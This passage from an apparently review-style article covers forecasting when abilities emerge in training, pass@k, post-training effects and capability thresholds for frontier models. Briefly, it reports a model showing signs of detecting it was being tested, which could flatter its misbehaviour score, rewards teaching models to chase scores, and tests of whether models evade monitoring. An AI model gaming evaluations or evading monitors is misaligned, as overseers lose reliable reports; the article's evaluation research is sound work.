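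Howe also tested for false alarms, because a warning that always goes off would precede every success. The test used ten models trained on text without repetition, which gave them no reason to learn copying, and five models with only one layer, which can't form the mechanism. The warning didn't go off in any of the 15.

Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. The next token in this language depends on the current token and the one before it, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. In ten runs where copying could not form, the simple rule gave ten false alarms.

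A combined rule, which Howe had specified before the runs, also required some early improvement in copying at the same test as the previous-token signal. This rule raised no false alarms in the same ten runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it correctly ranked when each run would learn to, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

Across all the experiments, the combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls the false-alarm rate "certified", which is too strong. If the runs are independent and have the same chance of a false alarm, zero in 33 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of less than 5% would take 59 runs without a false alarm. The altered language also shows that the rate depends on which blocked runs the experimenter chooses to build.

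### Testing the rule elsewhere

Howe kept the original rule unchanged and applied it once to new runs. The interval contained the arrival time in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of the ten runs with a new language of the original kind.

The fixed interval broke when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, and replaced the fixed number of steps with a multiple:

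event ≈ 1.19 × alarm step, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36

The new rule's intervals covered all five runs at an unseen learning rate, but they are much wider than the original rule's. After an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule predicts copying between steps 6,325 and 6,625, while the new one predicts it between 6,105 and 7,480. The new interval is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the spread between seeds in the first experiment, so five successes are modest evidence for the rule.

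Public checkpoints can show the order of events but can't test predictions of their timing. The previous-token head appeared before copying in the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 models that Howe examined. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens but copying wasn't. Copying had appeared by the next checkpoint tested, at 21 billion. All five Pythia models passed the copying criterion at the same public checkpoint, so there were no differences in timing to predict.

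Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Developers also rarely have spare training runs of a large model in which to block an ability. Howe proposes building a library of such runs, which seems practical for small models but expensive for large ones.

### What a useful forecast has to state

"The model will soon learn to copy" can hardly be wrong. A forecast that someone can check, and act on, has to include:

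1. The event, as a fixed criterion on a named test. Howe first defined events as half of a run's own maximum, and one late outlier was enough to move the date.
2. The lead time, measured from the alarm to the event. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor for fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave broadly. Of 24 alarms that could be compared with an event, four came early, 16 came at the event and four came late. The median lead was zero, so the monitor detects the change and doesn't forecast it.
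3. An interval, with the share of past events that fell inside it. The network of Hu and colleagues gave ranges meant to hold 80% of results, and they held 77.6%. The interval should also be narrower than one based on the dates of earlier runs.
4. The false-alarm rate, measured on runs where the event never happened. Suppose that one in ten abilities under watch will arrive, and that a monitor catches all of these but also raises an alarm for 20% of the rest. Out of 100 abilities, it raises 10 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so most of its warnings are wrong.
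5. The results on new settings, with the rule fixed in advance. In earlier experiments on small models, Howe had a signal with an apparent lead of 34,200 steps. It failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's changes to training.

The three methods that come closest to this standard have different gaps:

| | Snell and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Howe |
|---|---|---|---|
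| Event | Loss at which a score leaves chance | Accuracy at a later checkpoint | Copying advantage of 2 nats, twice in a row |
| Lead | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Up to 80% of the run | About 15% of the run |
| Interval | 90% range, with too few tasks to check it | 80% range that held 77.6% | 300 steps, held in 15 of 15 runs |
| False alarms | Not tested, since every task was learned | No alarm to test | 0 of 33 for the combined rule |
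| New settings | Refitted for a second training dataset | New seeds, data, model families and tasks | New width, language and learning rate |

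## Tracking capabilities through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A learning curve that rises smoothly through pretraining usually jumps or drops when post-training begins. Part of this shift may be a change in ability, but the model also quickly starts to respond to prompts as requests, format its answers differently and often write much more before answering. Tracking a capability from pretraining into post-training therefore requires testing checkpoints from both stages in a way that separates any change in ability from these other changes.

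### Why the curve breaks

Answer format alone can produce a large jump in scores. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics and scored every answer in three ways. The strict score required the right answer inside the pair of tags that training had rewarded. The lenient score required only the right answer, and the third score recorded only whether the tags were present.

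After a short period of reinforcement learning, strict accuracy had risen from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the wrapper from 9.2% to 53.3%, while lenient accuracy changed much less. Plotting only strict accuracy would make mathematical ability appear to have more than tripled. Over 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, but this is weak evidence of better reasoning. All the published scores fit a test of 120 questions, and if that was its length, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

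Reinforcement learning can also lengthen a model's reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a base model wrote an average of 3,248 tokens per competition problem before reinforcement learning and 6,504 after it. A tight limit on answer length would penalise the later model, while a loose one would let it do twice as much computation per question.

Evaluators can also test every checkpoint without written reasoning, by making it answer immediately. The resulting score is a good candidate for a curve that has to continue from pretraining into post-training, because the ability to solve problems this way depends heavily on pretraining. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity, and so lower loss, are better at solving problems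 without writing out their reasoning. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence of the same strong correlation in models that have since been fine-tuned. The score can't be inferred from the loss alone, because the OpenAI study found that some architecture changes also improve the ability.

### Testing before and after the same fine-tuning

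The break also makes it hard to compare two pretraining checkpoints by what they would be worth after post-training. A base model may know the material and fail the test because nobody has taught it the task format. The remedy is to test each checkpoint twice, once as it stands and once after a short fine-tuning that is the same for all of them:

1. Choose fine-tuning examples that teach the format of the test and as little of its content as possible. For a geography test, they could be history questions with the same layout.
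2. Fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint on the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps. Repeat with at least three seeds at a few checkpoints to see how much the result varies.
3. Try two or three learning rates at each checkpoint. Late checkpoints may need a lower one, for reasons explained below.
4. Test the original and the copy on the same questions, with written reasoning and without, under the same limit on length. Record a strict mark, a lenient mark and the share of answers that the marking program could read.
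5. Add a few tests that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, to see what it damaged.

The finished base model belongs in both series, and so do the post-trained checkpoints, which can have the same brief fine-tuning. The two curves then mean more together than either does alone:

| Score as it stands | Score after fine-tuning | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rising | Progress that the ordinary test can't detect |
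| Rising | Flat | The model is learning the format, or something else that fine-tuning supplies |
| Rising | Falling | Later checkpoints lose more when fine-tuned |
| Flat | Flat | No sign of progress, or too little fine-tuning to reveal it |

### Gains that stay hidden

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took checkpoints of OLMo 1B at even intervals through pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on several tasks, using up to 6,000 examples per task, and tested it before and after fine-tuning with four worked examples in the prompt.

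The tasks fell into two groups. On tasks like HellaSwag, the base model improved early in pretraining and levelled off by about step 342,000, and fine-tuning didn't help at any checkpoint. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning greatly improved the score at every checkpoint, and later checkpoints scored higher after fine-tuning than earlier ones. The model had been getting better at something MNLI needs, but this didn't show up when it was tested without fine-tuning.

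It is less clear how the size of this benefit changed across checkpoints. Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning, but also that the benefit grew until about step 424,000. The second statement fits the MNLI result better, because the benefit must grow if the base score stays flat while the fine-tuned score rises.

Fine-tuning on six thousand examples can teach a model much of a task as well as its format. The rise across checkpoints may therefore partly reflect how quickly each checkpoint learns MNLI, rather than how much of the task it could already do. All the checkpoint results also come from one small model, and the fine-tuning was not repeated with different seeds.

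In their experiments, early checkpoints did well after fine-tuning only if the test used the same prompt format as the fine-tuning examples. Later checkpoints did about as well with a plain instruction. If the two formats differ, part of the rise in the fine-tuned curve will come from later checkpoints being better at following instructions.

### When longer pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse

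Scores after fine-tuning can also fall as pretraining continues, even while the base model's scores keep rising. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion on every test before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC. That put it roughly level with a model fine-tuned after 1.5 trillion tokens.

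"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" attributes this difficulty to weights becoming more sensitive to change the longer a model trains. The paper tests this by adding random noise to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million weights, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete learning rate schedule. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. The improvement from extra training outweighed the extra damage only up to a point, which came earlier when more noise was added. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

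A simple two-layer linear network shows why this might happen. Such a network learns features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. If the n-th feature has size σ_n, the network has d inputs and the noise has variance γ², then learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by:

change in loss ≥ (2dγ² − σ_n) σ_n

If 2dγ² = 0.2, a feature of size 0.5 can lower the loss by up to 0.15, but one of size 0.1 raises it by at least 0.01. Each new feature adds some loss because noise can damage it, and the late features are too small to make up for this.

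The OLMo 1B result is harder to interpret than the small experiments because its checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as token count. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each small model, the harm depended on the task. Long pretraining eventually worsened the loss on general web text for four of six fine-tuning datasets, and the loss on the fine-tuning task itself for two.

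OLMo 7B showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for the 1B model, so larger models may avoid the problem or may only develop it after more training. Until someone has checked, a developer who picks a base model by its scores before fine-tuning takes a small risk of missing an earlier checkpoint that would perform better after fine-tuning. A few fine-tuning runs on earlier checkpoints would remove that risk.

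Broader evidence points to a milder problem, diminishing returns. For *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion weights from scratch and followed them through pretraining, continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Past a certain point, additional pretraining or post-training helped less and less. Continued pretraining on specialised data was crucial in preparing a model for the later stages, but it required precautions against forgetting general skills. If a model stops improving during reinforcement learning, the cause may therefore be in continued pretraining, two stages earlier, and more reinforcement learning would then be the wrong remedy.

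### Pass@k

So far a score has been the result of one attempt per question. Reinforcement learning makes it important to ask what a model can do in many. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will usually appear unable to solve it. Over 256 attempts, it fails every time with probability 0.98^256, or 0.6%, so pass@256 is 99.4%.

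| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 27.6% | 72.6% | 99.4% |
| 40% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice, the researcher draws n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and works out how often a random k of them would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

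Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. Suppose a model solves half the problems on a test in 4% of attempts each and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but its pass@256 is 50%, not the 99.4% you would get by applying the formula to the average. Pass@k can therefore distinguish a model that solves every problem some of the time from one that never solves half of them, even when their average success rates are the same.

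Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. On a four-option test, random guesses give a pass@16 of 99%. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, yet 256 random guesses would include the right one 22.6% of the time. Programs that have to pass a set of tests are much harder to get right by luck.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning only made a model more reliable, pass@1 would rise and pass@k at large k would not change. If it created new abilities, the trained model would solve problems that the base model never solved, given the same number of attempts.

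Yue and colleagues made this comparison in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that they found standard reinforcement learning often improved pass@1 but failed to raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered it. To see how pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. If training raises one success rate to 90% and reduces the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

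A plausible reason for such a limit is that reinforcement learning needs a success to reward. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, eight attempts have only a 0.8% chance of including a success, so the model learns almost nothing from the hardest problems. The curriculum paper argues that training needs some outside structure before rewards on these problems can help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that training on a stronger model's answers does raise pass@k, presumably because those answers contain steps the weaker model would hardly ever have found.

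The main reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. According to another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a 2025 study found that models can discover strategies absent from the base model if training lasts long enough and periodically resets the policy. "Absent" has to mean absent from a given number of samples, because a softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could produce any text given enough attempts.

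*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new skills by improving the simple steps that make them up. As with exact match on long answers, the success rates of the steps multiply. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 9,500 attempts, and its pass@256 is under 3%. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem in 35% of attempts. It could already do every step some of the time, but by the pass@k test it has gained an ability. Part of the dispute is therefore over whether to judge ability by steps or by whole problems.

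In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

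In an answer of some 6,200 tokens, 4% is about 250 choices, and each one changes everything the base model writes afterwards. These could well include the most important decisions, such as which method to try, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how much more capable the trained model is. The results over many attempts were also mixed. At 16 attempts, the trained model was still ahead of the base model, 40.0% to 30.0%. At 256, it solved 61.4% of the problems and the combination of the two models solved 67.5%, so reinforcement learning had removed some variety that the base model could restore.

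Du and colleagues looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before reinforcement learning and solved afterwards. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved all 29. But it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, and the problems counted as failures only because its most likely answer was wrong, so they were never good candidates for showing a new ability.

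The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from agents, models that use tools to work through a task. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent to search for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of 16. That is a big improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to establish what the original model can't do. If every task had the same success rate, and training raised it from 5% to 40% per attempt, the trained agent would succeed on 64% of tasks within two attempts, and the original model on 56% within 16.

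On present evidence, short reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and easier to grade, while longer or better-designed training can probably add new ones. The *Reward Modeling* survey suggests that this depends on the task, and that new behaviour is most likely near the limit of what the base model can do. Evaluators can test a particular run by choosing problems that the base model failed in several hundred attempts, then giving later checkpoints the same number of attempts.

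### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can also test pretraining checkpoints, in place of the short fine-tuning, but rewarding correct answers may teach the model the task. To avoid this, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave each sampled answer a fixed chance of a reward, regardless of its content. The rewards therefore carried no information about which answers were right, so any improvement had to come from the model and the prompts.

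They trained OLMo 2 7B checkpoints for 500 steps on invented school arithmetic problems, some runs with correct rewards and some with random ones, and found three stages:

- After 34 billion tokens, neither kind of reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points. They call this stage dormant.
- At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5% as it stood. Correct rewards raised that by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. This is the receptive stage.
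- After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the score was 13.5%, and random rewards alone added 26.8 points on average. They call this stage autodidactic, or self-taught.

Checkpoints with the same initial score could improve by very different amounts under reinforcement learning. Two that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The point in training at which reinforcement learning became effective also depended on the task. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the model's score to 97.5% on looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic.

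Mao and colleagues tested whether later checkpoints gain more from random rewards because they write better answers, so that the rewards reinforce good answers more often. They trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint still gained more, with 4.5 points versus 0.6 on one set of answers and 13.7 versus 2.9 on the other.

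The third stage is much less settled than its name suggests. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Several of the published charts show the best run at each checkpoint. The averages are a better guide, because choosing the best run requires the correct answers, which random rewards were supposed to exclude.

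It is also unclear what the random rewards bring out. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. A model can't practise arithmetic on random tokens, so it must have changed how it answers. The researchers accept that it may only have found a more reliable way to generate answers. Even then, the experiment shows that the checkpoint's low initial accuracy was not due to a lack of arithmetic ability.

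### What post-training loses

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task can lower its scores on others. Sun and Dredze measured the average proportional change in scores on tasks outside the fine-tuning set. After training on classification, where the answer is a label, their models' scores on writing tasks such as summaries fell by 61.4%. Training on writing tasks left classification scores unchanged, but the base models' classification scores were already near chance and had little room to fall.

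A model's average score can rise between two checkpoints even when the later one fails questions that the earlier one answered correctly. Counting such questions shows these losses. Over a longer series, a researcher can compare the number of problems the final checkpoint solves with the number solved by at least one checkpoint.

With one attempt per problem, however, that comparison greatly exaggerates forgetting. Suppose a model has a constant 50% chance of solving a problem. Over eight checkpoints, there is a 49.6% chance that it succeeds at least once and then fails at the last, which would look like forgetting.

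Repeated attempts make the count more reliable. *KARL* attempted each training task 16 times, grouped the tasks by whether they were solved every time, sometimes or never, and tracked how they moved between groups. A drop from 14 successes to 2 is strong evidence of a loss, but a drop from 2 to 0 is not, since a model that succeeds in 17% of attempts still has a 5% chance of failing all 16. Problems selected because they appear to have been lost need a second set of attempts at both checkpoints, because the selection favours problems on which the earlier model did unusually well by chance.

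The short fine-tuning can also help explain the remaining losses. If the model can solve a problem again after training on a few examples of the answer format from a different subject, post-training changed how the model responds but didn't remove the skill. If it still can't, an earlier checkpoint may be the only version that can solve the problem, which is a practical reason to keep the intermediate files.

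## Setting capability limits for frontier models

A capability limit ties a decision to a test score. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon unless it has safeguards against that use. Abilities mostly grow gradually and every test has some error, but the developer either releases the model or doesn't. Two almost identical checkpoints can therefore be treated completely differently if they fall on opposite sides of the limit.

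Suppose a rule requires safeguards once a model scores 150, the test has a standard error of 1 point, and the model's true score is 151. A single test will put the model below 150 about 16% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests and uses the lowest score, the chance rises to 58%. Even an honest developer can end up doing this, because it is easy to find a fault in a test that gave an unwelcome result and run it again. The rule therefore has to specify the number of tests and how to combine their results, as well as the score.

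### What frameworks and laws require

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the EU build on them. Some frameworks name the safeguards in advance. Others call for a second assessment after the developer has added safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum.

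The same report describes how developers test for dangerous abilities. They can start by comparing a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it may need no further testing. Otherwise, they can test for a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. In the most thorough method, developers give novices a simulated version of the whole task, with and without the model, and compare how well they do.

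Anthropic's rules on when to test its models have changed. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out a preliminary assessment, then a comprehensive one, then a decision about whether the model had reached a threshold. The comprehensive assessment was due when effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in effect since 8 July, centres on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. Thresholds still matter under this version, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

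The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and run lighter tests during development at points they choose, such as set intervals of time or training compute. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation during the assessment and capability gains after it.

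### How large a margin

A margin has to cover the model's growth before the next test, later gains from better elicitation, and error in the test itself:

margin = g·t + e + 1.65 × SE

Here g is growth in points per year, t is the time to the next test in years, e is the expected gain from elicitation, and SE is the standard error. The factor 1.65 leaves a 5% chance that measurement error exceeds its share of the margin.

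The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one ability estimate. According to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Its estimate for OpenAI's o3 is 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so the standard error is about 1 point.

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 160 on this index, and retesting older models with newer tools has typically raised their scores by 3 points.

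| Situation | Growth | Elicitation | Error | Margin | Act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | 3.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 151.8 |
| Tests every six months | 7 | 3 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 148.3 |
| Tests every three months, progress twice as fast | 7 | 3 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 148.3 |
| Weights released to the public, two years of use | 0 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 144.5 |

Public release needs the largest margin because the developer can't withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to use it. The figure of 13.8 is twice the yearly gain reported in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 analysis of 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year through improvements outside pretraining. This rate is a rough guide and probably high, because it comes from comparing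 different models and includes expensive post-training that few users could repeat.

Elicitation is the hardest part to estimate because it concerns methods nobody has found yet. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* therefore gives two forecasts per benchmark, one for a basic agent and one for an agent with better prompts, tools and supporting software. A safety limit should use the higher forecast. For the same reason, tests of a base model should include some fine-tuning.

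With a wide margin, the developer would add safeguards to models that are well short of the limit. At 14 points a year, the 8.2 points in the first row amount to seven months of progress. More frequent testing usually takes fewer resources than other ways of narrowing the margin.

### When models outgrow the test

A safety margin doesn't help if the test can't measure ability near the limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, researchers had guessed rather than measured how long many of these take humans, and the model was close to solving the whole set.

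A limit of 24 hours would fall well inside that interval, which spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate that Cotra gives. Such a result shows that the model can do fairly long tasks, but it is poor evidence that the model can't do much longer ones, which is what developers need to show when they argue that a model is below a limit.

METR published a new capability update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks, some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities kept improving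 exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These additions make the test harder to saturate, but timing people on tasks that last weeks is expensive, and open-ended work needs human graders, who can disagree. A 24-hour limit on the old tasks may also not be equivalent to a 24-hour limit on the new ones. The simplest remedy is to run several older models on both sets and work out the conversion while the old set still distinguishes between them. The results on judgement also suggest that a limit on automated research needs more than one score, because a model could far exceed the limit in coding and still be poor at choosing what to study.

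### Loss as a shared limit

Loss is less likely to saturate, because even a very good model can usually predict text a little better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity, or equivalently loss, could be used to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

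He favours loss because it summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, and can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. This account of his argument comes from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed article on the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves time to prepare.

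OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on unseen text from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

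How long developers have to prepare for a fixed limit on loss depends on how fast loss is falling. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732, so it would reach a limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, but in 17 months at the older rate.

Developers also cannot tell from a loss value which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz supports publishing the numbers but notes that differences in tokenizers, data and training methods make them hard to compare between developers. Measuring bits per byte on a common test text would address the tokenizer differences, but the text would have to stay secret to keep it out of the training data.

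### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports these figures from his post, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

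| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so their values aren't comparable. Within OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no measurable change in loss.

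Ivanov found that, at a fixed loss, models with public weights improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the pattern also holds for private models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown may be smaller than that, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

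Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or let the format of the test text differ more from that of the training data. None of these changes has to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a model look weak on a broad capability index, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results, which auditors could detect more easily.

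His third concern is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which could be less safe. A single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments. He also gives results from an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which misbehaviour scores (lower is better) fall as the base models get stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

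Kaplan accepts that this evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, which could lower its score without making it better behaved. He also concedes OpenAI's point that stronger base models are harder to monitor because they rely less on written reasoning, but he expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

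Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much humans still take part. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new frontier model in their own capability research. The two proposals are closer than the debate suggests, because Pachocki's limits already allowed for "other measurements". The first objection therefore applies mainly to using loss alone, but the second applies to any limit that includes loss, since even a partial role would give developers a reason to inflate it.

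### Meeting a threshold before anyone observes it

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company said in its amended S-1, its share prospectus, that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

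*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most but not all of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 70% of the extra speed, its contribution would be a factor of 1.7, with a range from 1.2 to 2.4. That range includes the threshold of 2, so the measurements could hardly have settled whether AI's contribution had reached it.

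Outsiders also had little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers a rival explanation in which AI-led research may have played little part. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

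Acting on expected progress makes sense when measurements are this slow and uncertain, and it serves the same purpose as a margin. Some evidence suggests that waiting to observe the progress would have meant acting too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. Nobody outside the company can check its expectations at the time, but publishing the forecast with a date and an interval would at least let others check it later.

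### A scale without equal units

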